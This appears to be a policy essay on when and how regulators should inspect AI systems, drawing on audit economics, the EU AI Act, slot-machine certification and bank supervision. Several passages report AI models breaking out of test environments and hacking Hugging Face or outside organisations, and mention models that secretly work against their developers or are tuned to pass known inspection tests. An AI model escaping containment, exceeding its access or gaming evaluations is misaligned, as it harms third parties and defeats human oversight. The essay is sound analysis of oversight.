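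Real checks are seldom perfectly random. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checking began.

### Why checks after harm can be cheaper still

Even if random audits cost less than auditing every bad outcome, a regulator can still wait until after harm and audit a random selection of bad outcomes. A lender that ignores a warning always has a bad outcome, so auditing just over one in eight bad outcomes is enough to deter it. When lenders comply, only a quarter of releases have bad outcomes, so the average audit cost per release falls to about *c*/32.

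The general argument comes from Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), he imagines a law that requires restaurants to install sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, and checking whether a restaurant has complied costs $500.

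Checking a restaurant costs $500. If the penalty is $100,000, a 2% chance of a random check is enough to make installing sprinklers worthwhile, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. Checking only after a fire reduces that to $5, because restaurants with sprinklers have fires only 1% of the time. Owners are still deterred from leaving out sprinklers because doing so would raise their chance of a check to 4%. Installing sprinklers doesn't reduce the chance of a random check, so under random inspections the regulator has to keep checking 2% of restaurants.

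Since checks after harm are rare, each one can be expensive and thorough. In the sprinkler example, requiring the system is worthwhile at up to $1,000 per check if the regulator checks everyone, $50,000 if it checks at random, and $100,000 if it checks only after fires. Shavell thinks this helps explain why courts examine more than regulators do. After a fire, a court might ask whether someone hung paper decorations too close to a halogen lamp, which a fire code may not cover. Similarly, a court's expert could spend months on one disputed loan model, but no regulator could afford to do that for every release.

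This advantage depends on the evidence surviving until the later audit. If it survives only with probability *r*, the regulator has to audit more of the bad outcomes to keep the same deterrent, and the cost in the lender example becomes *c*/(32*r*). At *r* = 1/4 this equals *c*/8, the cost of random audits at release, when the evidence is still fresh. If *r* is below 1/4, waiting for harm costs more. Shavell notes in a footnote that an accident can destroy the evidence of whether someone took precautions.

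### When the threat of liability is too weak

Companies respond to the threat of a later review only up to the amount they can pay, and only if someone is likely to bring a case. A restaurant with $10,000 in assets won't spend $2,000 on sprinklers if going without them carries a 4% chance of losing everything, because its expected loss is only $400. Random inspections could still make sprinklers worth buying, but only if they reached more than a fifth of such restaurants.

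In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that decide between rules enforced in advance and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, the cost of administration, the chance that a company can't pay for the harm, and the chance that nobody sues. Lawsuits are unlikely when the harm is hard to trace or is spread too thinly for any one victim to find a case worthwhile. Both could easily be true of a loan model that slightly raises thousands of people's interest rates.

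A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), illustrates the trade-off with a numerical example. Each company knows how much harm it might cause, anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000, but the regulator knows only the range. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, companies choose precautions to suit their own risks, but those precautions will be too weak if the companies can't pay in full for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

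In Shavell's example, liability alone does better than the standard alone when companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit. It still does better at $70,000 and 65%, but at $60,000 and 50% the standard alone does better. In the first two cases it is best to use both and to set the standard lower than it would be on its own, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

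Liability also works badly when companies underestimate the harm they might do. Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't, and finds that regulation can then be better. AI developers usually know far more than regulators about how they trained a system, but they may know less about its effects across a whole market, which a regulator can see by comparing many lenders.

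If companies face both a check before release and liability afterwards, someone has to decide whether passing the check protects them from liability. Shavell (2012) argued that it shouldn't, because regulators can't practically consider every worthwhile precaution, so a precaution may have been necessary even if they didn't require it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty, because courts make mistakes and the resulting risk can deter companies from useful activities. For AI, full protection would be hard to justify if the inspector saw only one early version, but a company that disclosed everything and followed the inspector's advice has a reasonable claim to a lower penalty.

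### Predictable or surprise inspections

A company that knows the date of an inspection can hide or fix problems beforehand. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment in which inspectors enforced restrictions on the sale of hake in fish markets. They visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and some more often than others. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. More visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule. Under predictable monitoring, the share of vendors who froze their fish, another way to evade the restrictions, also rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

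The result from fish vendors suggests that more inspections do not always increase compliance. A training pipeline is harder to hide than fish, but a developer could swap in a cautious version of its model before a quarterly visit much more easily than a vendor can move a crate.

Predictable inspections do have a use. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator that wants both to motivate a company and to learn how good its product is. They find that random checks, equally likely at every moment, are best when motivation matters most. Scheduled checks are best when the regulator mainly needs information, because a random check might come just after the last one, when there is little to learn. US aviation rules, for example, require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

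If both aims matter, their best policy exempts a company from further checks for a fixed period after each inspection. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and moves the rest to a pool for random checks. The lender might have no inspections for three months after its last one, then face the same chance of another each week. This policy wouldn't suit a developer that changes its model substantially during those three months.

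The best timing also depends on the kind of work being checked. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, study an employer who can fire a worker caught shirking on a long project. In their model, periodic inspections are best if effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random inspections are best if effort mainly delays a breakdown. Safety work at an AI developer is closer to the second case, which favours random inspections.

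Self-reporting can make scheduled inspections the better choice again. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) consider a company that can admit to breaking the rules. They find that the regulator can get the most compliance possible with predictable inspection cycles, which it suspends while the company is reporting a problem. The company benefits from reporting, so the regulator relies less on surprise.

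### How long a fault goes unseen

The frequency of inspections also affects how long harm lasts. Suppose a fault appears in the lender's model at a random moment and stays until an inspector finds it. If inspections take place every *T* weeks, the wait for the next one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* weeks, so the fault goes unseen for *T*/2 weeks on average. That is 26 weeks with annual inspections and 6.5 weeks with quarterly ones.

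That assumes the inspector always notices the fault. If each inspection finds it with probability *m*, the average delay is *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *m*)/*m*. With annual inspections that each catch half of the faults present, a fault would stay in place for 78 weeks on average.

Purely random inspections take longer on average to find accidental faults than evenly spaced ones. With the same number of visits per year and an equal chance of a visit at every moment, the average delay is *T*, the average time between visits, instead of *T*/2. This is because some gaps are much longer than others, and a fault is more likely to start in a long gap. But if a company knows the schedule, it can deliberately break the rules from the day after one inspection until the day before the next, so the inspector may never see anything. This is another reason to mix scheduled and surprise visits.

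The best interval between inspections can be calculated from their cost and the harm done by undetected faults. If an inspection costs *K* and takes place every *T* weeks, faults arise at a rate of *λ* per week, and each does *H* of harm per week until it is found, the combined weekly cost of inspections and undetected faults is *K*/*T* + *λHT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*K*/*λH*). With one fault a year, £20,000 of harm a week and a £100,000 inspection, the best interval is about 23 weeks. Because of the square root, a model that does a hundred times as much harm needs inspections only ten times as often. Inspections should also be more frequent when they cost less, and a check that costs almost nothing to repeat might as well run all the time.

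### Severe harm, imperfect auditors and new versions

In all of these models, money can measure harm and a penalty can deter it. In the lender example, a bad outcome scores only −1 for the regulator, so the regulator accepts a one-in-three chance of it. If the score were below −4, the regulator would no longer want the risky policy, even with promising data. Banning the policy would then work as well as a perfect audit and cost nothing to check. A simple restriction in advance may therefore be better than any well-timed inspection when the harm is irreversible.

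The models also leave out the risk that an inspection leaks the developer's secrets. Adding that risk to the cost of each audit would favour arrangements with fewer audits.

Outside their main example, Gillis and colleagues consider regulators that can't fully understand a complex model and might have to rely on a simplified description. If the regulator can use the description to distinguish the imprecise policy from the other two, but not the risky policy from the conservative one, the description is useless, because the lender and regulator disagree only about those two. A description that singles out the risky policy is just as crude but gives the regulator all the information it needs. An overseer should therefore decide what it suspects the company wants before choosing what to look at.

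Even then, an auditor will miss some violations. If an audit before release detects a forbidden choice with probability *m*, the regulator's score falls from 2.75 − *c* to 2 + 0.75*m* − *c*, so an auditor who catches half the violations is worth paying only if *c* is below 0.375. The lender also has nothing to lose by making the forbidden choice if the only consequence of being caught is having to switch to the conservative policy, so a fine for failing the audit would help.

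Companies can influence how well auditors understand their systems. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model firms that can invest in understanding their own algorithms, which lowers their compliance costs. But if that investment also makes violations easier for an auditor to find, a firm with violations to hide has a reason not to invest.

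The lender in the model releases its system once. If it released a new version every week, auditing each one beforehand would cost 52*c* a year, and much of the work would repeat the previous week's. Auditing only after a bad outcome would avoid most of these audits. But loans can take months to go bad, and by then the lender may have replaced its system dozens of times, so the regulator would first have to find out which version to audit. Gillis and colleagues don't address how often to audit a company, or whether a regulator with little money should audit a small firm that is probably breaking the rules or a large one whose violations are less likely but would affect more people.

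## One-off inspection, before release or on demand

A one-off inspection keeps the cost down and makes clear which version the findings describe. Its usefulness therefore depends a good deal on how the regulator picks that version and what the developer does afterwards.

### From the legal trigger to the remedy

Suppose it is 2028 and a financial regulator in an EU country wants to inspect the lender's model. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it generally leaves enforcement at financial companies to the authorities that already supervise them. The regulator first needs a legal ground for the inspection. Before a release, it often has one automatically, because the company can't launch without approval. After a release, it can act on a yearly plan or a newspaper article, as long as the statute lets it request access without a complaint.

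The regulator then writes the request, which should name the model version (say 3.2, in use since 1 March), the material, the legal basis and the deadline. If the regulator asks only for "the model", the lender can choose what to send. The material requested should depend on what the regulator wants to find out. To check whether the lender used applicants' religion, the regulator needs the list of inputs, the data-cleaning code and a sample of the training records. If it wants to know whether version 3.2 treats men and women alike, it needs a way to run the model on applications it chooses.

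The developer might send reviewers copies of the code and data, open a remote connection, or set aside a room with a computer that has no internet access. Reviewers with copies can run whatever they like at their own pace, while those in a reading room depend on the developer's machine and office hours.

The reviewers might begin testing by trying to rebuild the model from the code and data. An exact match is unlikely unless the lender recorded the random starting values, but a very different result would be a sign that some of the material is missing. The reviewers then run test applications, compare results across groups of applicants, and go back to the code to explain anything odd.

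The lender normally sees the draft findings and can correct mistakes. The final version should state which release the reviewers examined and what they left out. The remedy can be a request for changes, a fine or a ban on using the model. None of these automatically helps the people version 3.2 has already turned down, so the regulator may also have to order the lender to reconsider their applications.

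### How an inspection goes wrong

The lender can accidentally hand over the wrong version. Engineers may send the latest code from their main store while the live service still runs an older release with an emergency fix. The regulator can check by running a random sample of recent applications through its own copy and comparing the results with the lender's actual decisions. If the two models disagree on 2% of applicants, a sample of 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.98^150). This works for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. A chatbot's wording is usually partly random, so a reviewer would have to compare large batches of answers statistically.

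Testing can also take too long. A fault that affects one loan application in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of turning up in 500 random tests, and it takes about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. A loan model can process 3,000 applications in seconds, but for an AI agent that spends two hours on each task, 3,000 tests would take 250 days on one machine, or two and a half days on a hundred. An inspector with a slow connection and a four-week deadline would have to choose tests carefully, and reading the code first helps with that.

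An inspection before release can rarely be a surprise, because the developer decides when to release. The developer can therefore prepare, as the fish vendors did when inspectors' visits were predictable. It can also record the inspector's test questions and train the next version to answer them well, so the regulator needs new questions for every inspection.

Finally, the lender may replace version 3.2 a week after the inspectors leave, so there must be a rule for which changes require another inspection.

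### High-risk systems: data on request, code as a last resort

The AI Act doesn't require an outsider to inspect the lender's system before release. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including lending, hiring and marking exams, check their own compliance and sign a declaration. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems whose makers haven't fully applied the official technical standards, and AI in products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. For everything else, any outside inspection happens on demand.

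A lender must also write an assessment of how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before it starts using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027. An authority short of staff could use them to decide whom to inspect.

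When the authority inspects a system, Article 74(12) entitles it to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as its task requires. It can ask for a remote connection. Article 74(13) gives it access to source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge whether the system conforms, and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

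This order suits trained models, because the data and the tests usually reveal more than the code does, but it works badly for some questions. If the regulator wants to know whether the lender's program makes an exception for one postcode, a few lines of code would settle it in minutes, but the regulator has to show first that other methods can't. It only has to show that they are "insufficient", so it needn't try every conceivable test before asking. A reluctant lender could still spend weeks disputing whether the regulator has tried enough.

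Annex VII similarly gives notified bodies access in stages. They read the technical documentation and can see the datasets in full. They can require more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they run their own. When all other reasonable means have failed, they can ask for the trained model and its parameters, whereas a market surveillance authority's last resort is the source code. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply again. A certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, with periodic audits during that time.

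None of this binds the lender yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the lender's and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. National authorities may need the extra time, because by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

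Under the Act, a system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The lender would make a substantial modification if it started using its loan model to screen tenants, because that changes the purpose. It would also make one if it added phone-location data that it hadn't planned to use and this affected the model's accuracy or fairness. Monthly retraining on new loans doesn't count if the lender documented the plan and its limits from the start and stays within them.

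That exception makes frequent updates workable, but it is also the weakest part of the rule because the lender writes the plan. A plan that requires only 90% overall accuracy would allow a model to become much worse for a small group of applicants. Where a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The lender has no notified body, so it makes that decision itself.

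### General-purpose models: documents, then evaluation

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models don't need approval before they reach the market. Under Article 91, the office can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the office needs to judge compliance.

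The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for the next step, an evaluation of the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require the documents to be inadequate, so the office can go straight to an evaluation of the most capable models. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

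The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. Article 2 requires a decision requesting access to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The decision can also set minimum standards for performance, for the delay before each reply and for the volume of queries the connection can handle. Without such standards, a provider could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

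The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation. It can cover:

- the source code and the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, as well as the ordinary interface that customers' software uses;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running.

With the last of these, evaluators could pause a model halfway through a task, change some of its internal values and see whether it behaves differently. The list also includes "all levels of access granted to employees" and does not limit access to those levels. Employees can often use versions of a model without the filters applied to customers, so their level of access is valuable to someone looking for dangerous abilities. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

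Training data does not appear on the list. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably reach much of it, and the AI Office can ask questions about it under Article 91. But a provider would have more grounds to refuse access to the data than to the weights or the code, which the regulation names. By contrast, authorities that inspect high-risk systems have an explicit right to the datasets and a conditional right to the code.

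Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, a provider that could see the test queries might work out what the evaluators suspected, or prepare the next version for the same tests. But logs also help a company detect intruders and trace leaks. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, the missing records would make it harder to establish who did it. The Commission could reduce that risk by keeping its own log, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

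Each decision sets its own deadline, and the provider has to give access by then and without undue delay. Before the deadline, the provider can ask for more time, and the Commission then weighs the provider's reasons against any harm to the investigation. Another clause lets the Commission define the method and duration of real-time data sharing, so an evaluation could include a temporary live feed.

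Outside experts can do the work on the Commission's behalf. When it judges their independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible, as many people with the right skills have recently worked for a developer. The provider can object to an expert, but nothing in the regulation pauses the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

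If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets it take interim measures without inspecting first, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the law.

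### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

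The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It wrote to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates these letters to 1 September, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second and may then be fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes that the Commission can punish a refusal without proving that the company broke any other rule.

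Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, as Uuk recounts, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments.

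No Article 92 evaluation appears to have begun by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. They could end in a fine without anyone from the Commission looking at code or weights, because the rules don't require an evaluation first. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to do more than ask questions. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

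Staffing may explain some of the caution. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. That is about one for each company that received a copyright letter. On the earlier estimate, reading one fast-growing developer's code could take 32 of them. AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and expects enforcement for now to follow complaints rather than be systematic. With so few people, the power to appoint outside experts matters a great deal.

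### Models that nobody has released

The summer's incidents also raised the question of whether the AI Office can inspect a model before its release. In an August article, Stan argues that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

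*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, supports this. It exempts a company's own model only if the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights aren't affected. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into other organisations' systems might fail the second. Stanciuc reports another way the Act might apply despite the exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

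The AI Office has a stronger case when the internal model is an early version of one already on sale, because Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Its case is weakest for an entirely new model that has never been released outside the company. If the courts accept the narrower reading, the EU's only general power to inspect a frontier model would begin after the model might already have done serious harm.

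### China, Britain and the United States

Other countries have settled the timing differently. The American entry in the table is only a proposal.

| Country | When the authority looks | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| China | Filing around launch; inspections afterwards | The company's own assessment; on inspection, an account of its algorithms and training data, with technical support |
| Britain | On demand, with at least seven days' notice | A live system, or a test that the regulator has specified, over a remote connection |
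| United States (2025 bill) | Before deployment | Code, training data, weights and details of the training |

Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation services that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launch. Services must also update the filing within ten working days of a change. The filing describes the type of algorithm and includes a self-assessment. Rules from 2023 extended filing and security assessments to generative AI services for the public. During an inspection, a company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

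Chinese regulators thus learn of a release quickly, but a filing is mostly the company's own account. The associated technical standards do call for checks on the data. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee called for people to review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and required at least 96% of them to be acceptable. A dataset in which 3% of the items were bad would almost certainly pass, because a sample of 4,000 would contain about 120 bad items and the limit is 160. Such a test measures how clean a dataset is overall, but it would be nearly useless for finding one stolen book or a few hundred items planted to corrupt the model.

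In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, remotely watch a company's algorithms at work. Ofcom could, for instance, tell a video platform to set up an invented account for a 13-year-old and watch what the system recommends. Because Ofcom can view the live service, it has less reason to worry about seeing the wrong version, at least on that day, and it doesn't need to take away any code. But the company operates the system, and a week's notice gives it time to make adjustments. The power covers only services that the Act regulates, mainly social media and search, so it doesn't apply to the lender's model.

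The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go furthest in requiring inspection before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. On 24 September 2026, according to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Their bill faces the same deadline.

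### How regulators check a slot machine

Gambling regulators have used one-off code review for decades, and they have a good way to handle the wrong-version problem. A manufacturer sends a new slot machine's source code, hardware and payout calculations to the regulator's own laboratory or an approved private one. Engineers read the code, test the random number generator and check that the game returns the advertised share of the money staked. They also compile the code themselves, turning it into the program the machine will run, so they know the program came from the code they read.

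The laboratory then records a fingerprint of the program, using a calculation that gives a completely different result if a single character changes. An inspector can later calculate the fingerprint of the program on a casino machine and compare it with the one on the certificate. The inspector doesn't need to understand the code, and the check takes minutes. If the fingerprints differ, the machine goes out of service.

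The fingerprint check guards against a real kind of fraud. In 1989 Nevada regulators accused American Coin, which ran slot machines in bars and shops, of installing altered chips that kept the top jackpots from coming up. A laboratory that saw only the approved program could not have discovered this. But a match shows only that the program is the one the laboratory approved, so a mistake the laboratory missed will pass every later check. The check also relies on honest inspectors. In the 1990s Ron Harris, an employee of Nevada's gambling regulator with access to source code, rigged machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins.

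The method works for slot machines because the program rarely changes and sits in a box the inspector can open. A chatbot runs on thousands of the developer's computers, often in several versions at once while the developer compares them, so a fingerprint from one computer doesn't establish what the next one is running. Besides the weights, the chatbot's answers depend on hidden instructions from the developer, filters, and whatever documents or tools it can reach. Any of these can change within an hour while the weights stay the same.

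Frequent updates cause more trouble. If the laboratory takes four weeks to review a release and the developer issues one every week, each certificate describes a version that is already four releases old. To release only certified versions, the developer would have to hold every update for four weeks, including urgent security fixes, and the laboratory would need four teams working in parallel to keep up. A fingerprint also cannot separate important changes from trivial ones, because correcting a spelling mistake alters it as thoroughly as retraining the whole model.

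Online gambling has a milder version of this problem. In Britain, an approved test house examines a new online game before release, but the Gambling Commission lets operators make minor changes after testing them in-house. In an annual audit, the test house reviews how operators handled those changes, and operators must monitor how much their live games pay out. Even in gambling, where fingerprints have been most useful, regulators added continuing checks once the software moved to the company's own servers. Fingerprints work better when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the file stays fixed and each user can confirm that it matches the one the laboratory tested.

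## Continuous access to a company's code, data and staff

British gambling regulators had to add continuing checks once games moved online and began to change after approval. AI developers change their software far more often, so an overseer might prefer permanent access. The company can send the overseer material on a schedule, the overseer can hold a standing right to look, or its staff can work inside the company. Many regulators combine these methods.

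### Reports, a right to look and people on site

Scheduled reports require the fewest resources from the overseer. Large US banks send their supervisors some reports every day and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to send summaries to a state office, by default every three months. The summaries cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

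The lender from earlier examples might send its regulator weekly approval rates by sex and postcode, along with a list of new releases. A program could scan these for anything odd, much as FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, scans records of share trades for signs of manipulation. This works only for figures in a standard format, so the regulator would see approvals fall in one postcode but not the engineers' discussion of why.

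An overseer with a standing right of access receives material only when it seeks it out. If a weekly figure looks wrong, the regulator can open the lender's code store the same afternoon, without first drafting a request that names a version and a legal ground. The lender also can't prepare for a particular inspection because it doesn't know when the regulator will look. But the regulator needs staff who know where to look, and on most days they may not look at all.

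An overseer's staff can learn things on site that nobody writes down. They can sit in on the meeting where managers decide to release a model despite a failed test, or ask an engineer why a check was dropped from the release list. Inspectors already work this way in American slaughterhouses, and the European Central Bank's on-site teams get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. But the overseer's staff have to choose which meetings to attend, and the company's employees may talk differently in front of an overseer.

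### The case for permanent supervision

Bank supervisors use all of these methods and have two further advantages. They can decide for themselves what to ask for and how to act on the answer, and the same team follows one company for years. Advocates of supervising AI companies this way call it dedicated continuous supervision. Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would give supervisors the power to forbid or delay a model's release, order changes to the model, or reverse a release.

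In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight largest banking groups, or 120 to 160 in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally posts at least two resident inspectors to each of the country's 54 nuclear plants. Being on site matters more for a reactor than for a bank, whose records a supervisor can read from anywhere. One US bank regulator keeps staff permanently in the largest banks' offices, while British regulators mostly don't.

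One reason to copy this in AI is that a developer, like a bank, can get into trouble between annual inspections, particularly while it is using a new model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An overseer who arrives in the month before release would be too late to catch that kind of incident.

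Large developers are hard to understand from outside. A newcomer might need months to learn which team is responsible for which safeguard and which internal tests people take seriously, and a visiting inspector would have to start again each time. A supervisor who can ask for anything is also harder to game than a fixed reporting form, since a company can learn to look good on any measure it knows in advance.

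Supervision on this scale makes sense only if accidents could be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. Three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so giving each one a team the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people in total. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would fill two such teams. Financial regulators usually charge the companies they supervise, and frontier developers could easily afford the fees. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

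Supervisors would read only some of what they could access. The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank manages its own risks properly, and examines the underlying data when a question is important or an answer looks doubtful. At an AI developer, supervisors would probably start with the evidence that the company's own safety team uses, such as logs of models' actions and written reasoning. They might examine the training data if they suspected someone had planted harmful examples in it. Some advocates of supervision think supervisors would rarely be interested in the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

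That seems right for most routine work, but some of the most important questions are about what the training rewarded. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is trying to find out whether OpenAI's training encouraged this behaviour. It needs records of how OpenAI intervened in the training to answer this, and a supervisor with the same question would need them too.

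### Capture, and what the company chooses to show

Supervisors who spend years with one company can come to share its point of view. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an overseer starts serving the industry instead of the public. The other form involves material gain, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a well-paid job there. Permanent supervision makes both forms more likely than occasional inspection does. It also gives supervisors wide discretion, and much of their work is secret, so outsiders may not notice when they become too lenient or too demanding.

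Wills lists remedies that other industries use. Regulators can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, have a second agency do some of the same checks, and make supervisors wait before they take a job with a company they supervised. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking such a job. Rotation, however, discards the detailed knowledge that justified having a dedicated team. Checking the same safeguard at several companies at once is a more attractive remedy. Bank supervisors did more of this after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that they had studied each bank in isolation and missed the risks that banks posed to one another.

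Even a team of twenty depends on the company to organise its information, because thousands of employees produce far more than the team can read. A developer could hide an awkward test result among routine ones, or discuss it only in person. Supporters of continuous access reply that a company caught doing this can expect much more intrusive scrutiny, and that occasional inspectors depend even more on the company's choices. The second point is convincing, but the first assumes that supervisors will act when they become suspicious.

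Supervisors don't always make a company fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time, and more access to its records would not have solved that.

### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

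The longest public record of continuous code review comes from Banbury, Oxfordshire. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre there, under an agreement with the British government, to examine the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work. From 2014 an oversight board published annual reports. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

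| Year | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Evaluations of operators' networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

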